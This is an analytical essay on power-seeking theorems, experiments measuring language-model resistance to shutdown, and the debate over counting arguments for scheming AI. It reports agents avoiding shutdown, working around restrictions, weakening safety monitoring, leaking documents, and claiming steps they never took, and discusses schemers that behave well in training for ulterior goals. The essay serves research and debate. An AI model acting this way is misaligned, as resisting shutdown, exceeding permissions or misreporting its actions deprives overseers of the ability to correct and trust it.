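The conditions exclude the reward function that assigns zero to everything. Permuting zeros changes nothing, so if an agent without rewards tends to stay in the first room, no permutation can make it leave.

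### Does better training make agents easier to redirect?

Based on this comparison, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more impressive. If an agent gets a reward only in the game's starting state, any reasonable algorithm will teach it to stay there. If we move that reward to the end of the game, only a very good algorithm will teach it to win.

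Turner made a similar prediction about agents rewarded for being in particular parts of the enormous map in the game *Minecraft*. Weakly trained agents would wander around near the start. Most of the map is far away, so better-trained agents would tame a horse and head for the Nether, a region where each block travelled counts for eight in the ordinary world.

The speculation is convincing as a claim about what training makes possible, since no reward can direct an agent to an outcome it never finds. But developers improve training on tasks that people want done, and those improvements needn't carry over to permuted reward functions that nobody would write. Some improvements, such as training agents to stop whenever someone asks, work against retargetability.

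In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli wrote that training an agent was not yet dangerous, because agents couldn't learn the complex sequences of actions needed to keep running against their designers' wishes. That claim is out of date, because agents can now do some of the things Turner and Tadepalli thought they couldn't. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had worked around restrictions during tests and internal use, and OpenAI described agents that had weakened its safety monitoring. These incidents don't show how the agents would have behaved if training had rewarded different outcomes.

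### Reward as a signal instead of a goal

Turner and Tadepalli also speculate that different reward functions would give advanced agents different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that trained agents generally do not optimise reward. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

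In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing any rubbish in the middle of its view. Training doesn't give the robot the goal of getting the button pressed, because computations about the button didn't help earn the reward.

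The training criterion doesn't require agents to want reward, since it only compares the reward functions used in training with the behaviour that results. However, Turner's essay removes the simplest reason to expect the criterion to hold, which is that agents pursue reward for its own sake and so would follow it wherever we moved it. If reward only strengthens what an agent already does, the effect of moving it depends on what the agent happens to do in training.

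Rewards that the agent never receives have no effect on its training. Suppose there are ten outcomes with ten different rewards, and the agent only ever reaches the same three outcomes in training. The rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 3,628,800 ways, but these produce only 720 different training signals. Each signal is shared by 5,040 assignments that differ only in rewards the agent never receives. Swapping the rewards of two outcomes also makes no difference if the outcomes always occur together in training. In CoinRun, moving the reward from the coin to the right-hand end of the level would have changed nothing in training, because the coin was always at that end.

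A critic on a forum objected that Turner was treating important systems such as AlphaZero, a game-playing program that plans ahead, as minor exceptions. If an agent searches for the outcome with the highest score, changing the scores redirects it more directly. Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument, but for a different reason. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about getting it. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider agents that pursue reward more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them spontaneously.

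### Shaping and pretraining

Designers often add small rewards for progress towards a distant goal, which is called reward shaping. If they want an agent to fetch the torch in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they might reward it for opening each door on the way. If we then swap the torch's reward with the amulet's, the small rewards still lead to the torch, so the agent may never find the amulet. For the criterion to hold, the shaping must be at least as helpful after the swap, and designers have no reason to shape rewards for goals they don't want.

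Pretraining on human writing creates another asymmetry. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model may already accept shutdown almost every time, or resist it almost every time. Rewarding the rarer behaviour can strengthen it only if the model sometimes tries it, as in the chocolate example. Agents trained from the same pretrained model also all start with the same bias, whereas random starting weights vary between training runs.

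Turner points out that trained agents can also be easier to analyse than optimal ones. A rare event that never happens during training can't affect what the agent learns, even if it would break the exact symmetry that the theorems about optimal policies require.

### What is θ for a language model?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. At least three of its inputs could serve as θ.

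| What we treat as θ | What a permutation would rearrange | What the majority would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in post-training | Which outcomes earn reward | Agents that developers could train from one pretrained model |
| Training documents | Which behaviours the documents show | Models that could result from different texts |
| Prompt | Which outcomes someone asks for | Requests that people could make to one finished model |

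Turner and Tadepalli's argument is about changing the reward used in training. Evidence that prompts can redirect a trained model doesn't establish their argument, because a prompt doesn't change what training would have produced under other rewards.

The prompt is the easiest of the three to permute. Suppose a prompt gives 10 points for shutting down, 5 for saving one report and 0 for saving another, and tells the model to get as many points as possible. A model that follows instructions perfectly is 2-retargetable away from shutdown, like the utility maximiser in Pac-Man. This is no cause for concern, because the model shuts down whenever the prompt makes that the best option. It avoids shutdown under most permutations of the points, but that would matter only if people wrote prompts by shuffling the points.

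If θ is the set of training documents, the earlier point about imitation applies. Nobody can swap accepting and resisting shutdown in everything people have written, but researchers could run a smaller test by training copies of a model on artificial documents that differ only in how AI systems respond to shutdown.

### Experiments that vary the prompt

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

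An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. When researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep requesting problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being asked to shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

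These experiments show that prompts can redirect models from resisting shutdown to accepting it, but the theorem requires redirection the other way, with the same permutations turning every prompt that leads to acceptance into one that leads to resistance. The instructions also state the desired behaviour, which is different from giving the model another goal and seeing whether it resists shutdown to achieve it. Thorstad adds that the models were tested on a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that resistance was hard to eliminate in only one of the thirteen models.

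Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested redirection in both directions using InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. Each prompt ended with a short instruction. One version told the model to prioritise finishing its objective and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept human overrides. Another model then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. The table gives the share of responses that did so for six versions of the open model Qwen3.

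| Version of Qwen3 | Told to preserve its ability to act | Told to accept overrides | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| 30B Base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

If we treat the addition as θ, it has two possible values, and swapping them reverses the more common response in all six versions. This is retargetability in both directions. One value favours avoiding shutdown and the other favours the opposite, so there is no majority for avoiding shutdown. The result is unsurprising, because the additions are more or less instructions to behave in the way the judge looks for.

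The evidence is mixed on whether better training makes models easier to redirect. The gap is much larger in the Instruct and Thinking versions, which were trained further, than in the Base versions. But the larger model has a wider gap than the smaller one only in the Instruct version. The smaller differences may not mean much, since Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting changes of a few percentage points.

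### Experiments that vary the circumstances

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do with tools as well as what they write. In each of 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. The study used two other models to judge each agent's behaviour and fixed rules to check the record of its tool use.

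Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse a decision of this kind in 26.4% of episodes. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the person needed didn't happen. In 43%, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the record showed that it had never taken the step it promised or claimed to have taken. Agents resisted in 69% of episodes where the decision was about giving up access or computing power. This is the study's closest measure of whether agents hold on to resources.

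The researchers changed one of eight pressures at a time, including how serious the consequence was and whether anyone would review the agent's actions. Agents blocked the outcome in 24% of episodes when they faced deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction. Replacing deletion with restriction was also the only change that reduced resistance in which agents cited their own fate.

Zhang and colleagues cite the 2021 theorem as a reason to expect such behaviour, but their comparisons change the agent's circumstances, not its goal. The comparisons show that the behaviour occurs and what makes it more common, but not whether most other goals would produce it or why the agents resist. Clark calls it an open question whether leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

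Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted in 64% of episodes and Gemini 4 Argon in only 4%, although Google developed both. This comparison is limited evidence about training, because the two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the change to their rewards.

Some earlier experiments came closer to varying the goal. Zhang and colleagues report that Aengus Lynch and colleagues found that a conflict between a model's goal and its company's new direction was enough to make models leak confidential documents. That comparison tests whether a conflict matters, but it doesn't test the effect of permuting the values of several outcomes. Results also differ across studies. A threat of deletion made Gemini 3 Pro scheme more in one study, while in another, telling agents that they would be permanently terminated had no clear effect on how often they broke a rule to save effort.

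These experiments also measure power-seeking indirectly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes refusal to shut down as a proxy for it. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems has kept itself running, but it hasn't necessarily gained access to a wider range of outcomes.

### An experiment that varies the amount of training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on the same 76 InstrumentalEval scenarios at each of 16 stages of training. After training on example answers, 25.0% of the model's responses contained the kind of reasoning the test is designed to detect. This rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

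The developers then used reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer is correct. The rate reached 46.1% at step 200, fell to 22.4% by step 800 and ended at 11.8%. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 35.5% after training on examples to 22.4% at the end.

A developer who stopped at step 200 would therefore have released a model with nearly four times the final rate, although the reward function didn't change. The probability of an outcome can depend heavily on when training stops, as well as on θ. The result also doesn't fit the expectation that reinforcement learning steadily makes a model more inclined to seek power.

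The height of the peak is uncertain, because two judge models agreed on only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% at the end. The test also measures the model's written responses, not its actions. Above all, Alparslan and colleagues didn't compare reward functions, so the experiment can't show whether this training process meets Turner's criterion.

### A direct test of the criterion

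A direct test would start with one pretrained model and train separate copies on permuted rewards. For example, an agent in a simulated office could end each task by shutting down, submitting a short report or submitting a long one. Three different rewards can be assigned to these endings in six ways, so training 20 copies on each assignment would take 120 runs.

Suppose that giving shutdown the highest reward produced agents that shut down 95% of the time. If moving that reward to either report produced agents that submitted that report at least 95% of the time, and the other arrangements gave similar results, this would be good evidence that the criterion holds in the office. If the pretrained model already tended so strongly to stop that the trained agents submitted the rewarded report only 40% of the time, the criterion would fail.

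Researchers could then put the same agents in a new situation where shutting down would prevent them from finishing a task. Agents trained on different rewards might behave differently there, or they might all keep the habits of the pretrained model. If they all behaved alike, the choice of reward would have changed what they did in the office but not how they responded to shutdown in the new situation.

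## Is this the same argument as counting possible schemers?

A similar counting argument is made about scheming, which means behaving well in training as a means to an ulterior goal. The argument is that many ulterior goals would lead a model to behave well in training and few honest goals would, so training probably finds a schemer. Critics reply that the same reasoning leads to a plainly false conclusion about ordinary neural networks. Turner later called both power-seeking papers counting arguments too, although they count something different.

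### Carlsmith's counting argument

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers models that pursue goals by planning and know they are in training. Suppose developers reward such a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. It might collect them for several reasons.

| Kind of model | What it ultimately wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Coins in this episode | They are its goal |
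| Reward seeker | Reward in this episode | Coins earn reward |
| Model with a misgeneralised goal | Something that closely accompanies coins in training | Pursuing it also collects coins |
| Schemer | Something beyond the episode, such as more paperclips in the world | Good behaviour now may bring power later |

Every kind of model except the schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as it cares about what happens after the episode. In this sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn high reward.

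The claim that almost any long-term goal would lead to scheming is a form of instrumental convergence, so the power-seeking theorems may seem to support it. But scheming serves a model's goal only if the goal survives training and an AI that has it later gains power, and Carlsmith doubts both. Training keeps adjusting a schemer, so its goal may change. Similarly, someone who stacked bricks for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine rewired their brain to stack bricks better, might end up caring about bricks. Also, if all schemers behave alike in training, a schemer's goal could drift from paperclips to staples without affecting its reward, and scheming would then do little to protect the original goal.

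Even if the premise is true, getting from "more possible schemers" to "probably a schemer" takes a further step. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument takes this step directly, by treating stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, as equally likely to select each model that earns high reward. Carlsmith isn't sure how to justify this assumption. Training might favor some kinds of models over others, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may well eat at a Mexican restaurant in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one.

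Training may also be able to overcome a large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Suppose the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough. Carlsmith's rough understanding is that a very large training run may have over a million. The steps only help if something in training favours non-schemers, and Carlsmith suggests that the extra computation needed for scheming might be enough to do this.

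Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. By contrast, the possibility that a model might behave well in training because it wants its developers to get a raise deserves little weight, because so few goals work this way. Carlsmith admits that this version is informal and unprincipled. Considering other factors as well, Carlsmith estimated a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if the trained system is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

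### Why the same reasoning implies that networks can't add

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the reasoning to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can give any answers on new examples. There are far more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by the same logic training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

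Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to each pair, whether or not it is the correct one. The training data contained only 992 problems, so the number of functions that get all of them right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

Only one of these functions always adds correctly. If we picked one at random, it would have roughly a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of the other problems right. Yet networks trained on this task generalise to new problems.

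This happens even though networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit their training examples but fail on others. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, and their weights were usually close to weights that ordinary training finds.

The example refutes the strict counting argument, at least if we count functions. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy version, since there are many ways to overfit too. Carlsmith replied with another story about Bob, who lived in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and spent his free time playing golf. The number of cinemas was a poor guide to what Bob did, but Carlsmith would still consider the number of Chinese restaurants when guessing where he ate.

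In Carlsmith's analogy, one game of golf is weak evidence about Bob's taste in food. But people have trained many networks that generalise, and scheming is also a question about how training generalises to new situations. The overfitting example should therefore reduce our confidence in the hazy argument by more than the analogy suggests, though it doesn't show whether gradient descent favours schemers. Carlsmith asks what property networks that generalise share with non-schemers but not with schemers. It can't just be consistency between training and deployment, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both.

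Belrose and Pope suggest some reasons why training might not produce schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when a subtle clue reveals that it can escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which may make long chains of strategic reasoning hard to learn. These points are relevant, but Belrose and Pope present them only briefly. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That estimate needs much more support than the failure of an argument for scheming, which by itself only returns us to what we believed before hearing the argument.

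### Functions and weights

Evan Hubinger, who had made a counting argument for scheming in talks, replied that nobody should count functions. He said that his own argument had always been about parameterisations, meaning the different settings of a network's weights, or the different programs, that can produce a function. (Weights are parameters of the trained network here, not the θ of the retargetability theorem.)

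A toy network shows why this matters. It has two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, and it answers yes to an input (x₁, x₂) if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The only possible inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Suppose the training data is a single example, the input (1, 0) with the answer yes. Fitting it requires w₁ to be positive, which leaves three functions the network can compute.

| Answers to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) | Weights that produce them | Share of the weights that fit the training data |
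|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | w₂ is positive | 1/2 |
| Yes, no, yes | w₂ is negative but smaller in size than w₁ | 1/4 |
| Yes, no, no | w₂ is negative and larger in size than w₁ | 1/4 |

"Always yes" is one of three functions, but it has half the volume of weights, meaning that half the range of possible weights produces it. Picking weights at random therefore favours the simplest function, even though picking functions at random doesn't.

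Hubinger made the same point with programs. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Many different programs compute that line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it and many ways to memorise the points. If the shortest program for the line is ten bits shorter than the shortest program that memorises the points, then at any fixed length that fits both, the line program has ten more spare bits. It therefore has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many versions as the memorising program. Counting programs thus predicts generalisation, so the overfitting example doesn't refute that way of counting.

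Turner was not convinced that Hubinger's argument had been about weights, because Hubinger had said in one talk that there was only one training saint, while many different weights would produce the same saint. Hubinger answered that he had been simplifying for an audience. When asked at a talk what he meant by "model space", he had said that he meant either weights or functions, and that the two were close to one-to-one. So he probably did have weights in mind some of the time, but he hadn't distinguished them from functions, and the difference between them explains why networks can add.

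Turner's more important objection was that Hubinger agreed nobody understood the space of weights well enough to make such an argument effectively. Belrose added that "more weights produce schemers than saints" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. This seems right. Hubinger's reply defends the form of the argument but leaves the conclusion unsupported until somebody measures or estimates the volumes.

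### Does volume predict what gradient descent finds?

Some evidence suggests that volume is the right thing to measure. Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trained networks to compute a Boolean function, a rule whose output is true or false. They estimated how often two variants of gradient descent found each possible function and how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it, and the two probabilities were close.

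Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the same comparison for a range of network designs and datasets. The probability that gradient descent finds a function correlated "remarkably well" with the probability that random weights produce it, given the training data. Random weights strongly favoured simple functions with low error. Smaller differences depended on how the researchers set up the training.

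These results explain why counting functions goes so wrong, and Turner accepts that they make volume a much better basis for a counting argument. But they come from networks that learn from labelled examples, where researchers can list the functions they are comparing. Nobody has a comparable list of the behaviours that count as scheming. Hubinger approved of using mathematical models of random networks, but said it is quite tricky to connect the networks' low-level properties to something like deception.

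Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one commenter argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. A program could contain the instruction "the goal is" and then read whatever is in the next part of its memory. That instruction is short, and almost anything that could be in the memory would make the system a schemer. The instruction "the goal is helpfulness" is longer and leaves less room for variation.

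This assumes that the system has a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, because keeping all the information that might be useful for some other goal takes a lot of resources. They also doubt that a built-in objective would necessarily lead to scheming. Suppose a hospital's planning system generates many plans and picks the one that another network rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. As the system searches through more plans, they expect it to settle on something silly, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, rather than blackmailing the hospital into cancelling surgery.

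The commenter also pointed out that a schemer must be good at deception and long-term planning, and that counting arguments are evidence against a network having these abilities. But anyone asking about scheming in very capable AI is already assuming that training has produced these abilities. Once a system can plan well enough, almost any long-term goal is compatible with good behaviour in training. The CoinRun agents couldn't plan like this, so putting the coin in random places was enough to change what most of them pursued. The commenter agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

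"Simple" can also mean different things for programs and for networks. Belrose has said it would be shocking if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If Belrose is right, we can't learn much about gradient descent from the goal slot or the ten spare bits.

### More recent versions of the dispute

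*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on some maps, and friendly goals may likewise take up a larger or smaller share of the possibilities depending on how we describe those possibilities. The post also illustrates this with Bertrand's chord problem. According to the post, counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

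A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any description. For example, very few of the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author answered with an example from biology. Among possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, yet evolution produces legs without much difficulty. The author doesn't claim that friendliness is as easy to select for as legs, only that we can't infer the difficulty from the fraction.

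In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Evolution doesn't have to find each protein from scratch. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get one by modifying the other. Developers similarly build on earlier models and on data from people, so Gyges argues that the number of possible minds doesn't matter much. This is a good objection to treating AI systems as random draws from all possible minds. It is less effective against Carlsmith, who counts only models that do well in training and worries that training can't separate them.

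### Counting inputs and counting outputs

The main difference between the scheming argument and the retargetability theorem is that Carlsmith holds the reward function fixed and asks which models training could produce, while Turner and Tadepalli vary the reward function. Krakovna and Kramar use the retargetability theorem, but their result is closer to Carlsmith's argument because they count the goals that one agent could have learned from one training process.

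| | Retargetability theorem, applied to training | Krakovna and Kramar | Counting argument for scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Reward functions that developers could use | Goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training | Models that would earn high reward |
| How it compares them | Permutations of the values of outcomes | Permutations of the rewards of unvisited states | No agreed method: goals, functions, programs or volumes of weights |
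| What equal weights would require | Developers are equally likely to use each permuted version | Training is equally likely to instil each permuted version | Gradient descent is equally likely to find each model, or each equal volume of weights |
| What evidence could replace the count | How developers choose rewards, and what agents learn from permuted rewards | How trained agents behave in new situations | Which functions gradient descent finds, and tests for ulterior goals |

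Unlike the scheming argument, the theorem has a proof that one set outnumbers the other. The proof pairs each reward function that favours A with n others that favour B. Carlsmith acknowledges that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems to be infinite, and that the argument therefore needs a measure such as volume instead of a count.

The symmetries of a network can't easily supply the missing proof either. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes, so it can't turn a non-schemer into a schemer. Other ways of shuffling the weights would usually break the network. To use the retargetability theorem here, somebody would have to find a permutation that turns every non-schemer into a schemer, and nobody has suggested one.

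Belrose and Pope's example therefore doesn't undermine the theorem's proof. Their count of functions is also correct, since almost all the functions that fit the 992 problems get most other problems wrong. But the prediction that gradient descent will find one of these functions is false.

We can construct a closer analogue of the theorem by treating the answers to the 992 problems as the input to training and shuffling them. Nearly every permutation would be nonsense, and a network trained on it wouldn't learn to add. But we can't conclude anything from this about the networks people train, because people use the correct answers. This is the random-goals objection, which doesn't depend on the biases of gradient descent.

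The two gaps are separate. If we understood gradient descent perfectly, we would know what each reward function produces, but we still wouldn't know which reward functions developers will write. We could also know exactly which reward function they will use without knowing which of the models that do well on it will come out of training.

### Turner's change of view

In the November 2021 post, Turner was enthusiastic about the new results and saw a large n as a reason to expect alignment to be difficult if most outcomes that require power are bad. Turner was also excited about the training criterion, which seemed to extend the reasoning to agents trained by reinforcement learning.

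This enthusiasm had faded by the time Turner posted the 2022 paper on a forum, after a leading machine learning conference had accepted it. Turner had delayed sharing it, partly because of other research and partly out of worry that it would encourage a misguided view of AI systems as utility maximisers. Turner also said that both papers made the mistake of assuming that agents pursue reward, though the 2022 paper did so less strongly than the 2021 paper. Still, Turner called the theory beautiful and thought that the newer paper, unlike the older one, "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes".

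Turner was harsher in a 2024 memo that quoted a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay at length, concluding that the counting argument provides essentially no evidence that ordinary language models will become schemers. In a footnote, Turner claimed to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers on them, the 2021 and 2022 papers. Turner also regretted having spent thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, work motivated by the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward.

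The footnote doesn't explain why the papers are irrelevant, so we have to look at the reasons in the rest of the memo. Not all of those reasons apply to the 2022 theorem.

The memo's main argument is that we can't count functions with some property and conclude that gradient descent will probably find one. This is a strong objection to the strict argument for scheming. But the retargetability theorem doesn't count the functions that gradient descent might find. If we apply it to training, p(A | θ), the probability that training on θ leads to A, already includes any biases of gradient descent. A strong enough bias could stop the training process from meeting the theorem's conditions, but counting weights instead of functions wouldn't affect the theorem.

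The memo's point about reward is more damaging to the 2021 paper, which is about agents that maximise reward perfectly. The 2022 theorem doesn't require agents to want reward, though Turner's point still makes the training criterion harder to establish.

The memo is also narrower than the footnote suggests. It covers models that developers train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback, and it explicitly excludes systems deliberately trained to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training capable systems for a very long time on the outcomes of their actions, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce agents with broad goals, though not necessarily disaster. The 2022 paper's discussion of reinforcement learning is mostly about agents trained on outcomes, so the memo's reasons for optimism about lightly adjusted language models don't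 apply to it.

In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, a critic asked Hubinger whether the instrumental convergence argument for doom is also unsound, since it too rests on the claim that most functions of some kind have a bad property. Hubinger answered that instrumental convergence provides meaningful evidence, but that the count has to be over algorithms instead of functions. That answer doesn't help Turner and Tadepalli, whose theorem counts neither. To turn their count into a forecast, they need to know how likely developers are to use each reward function, and the memo is right that a count can't provide those probabilities.
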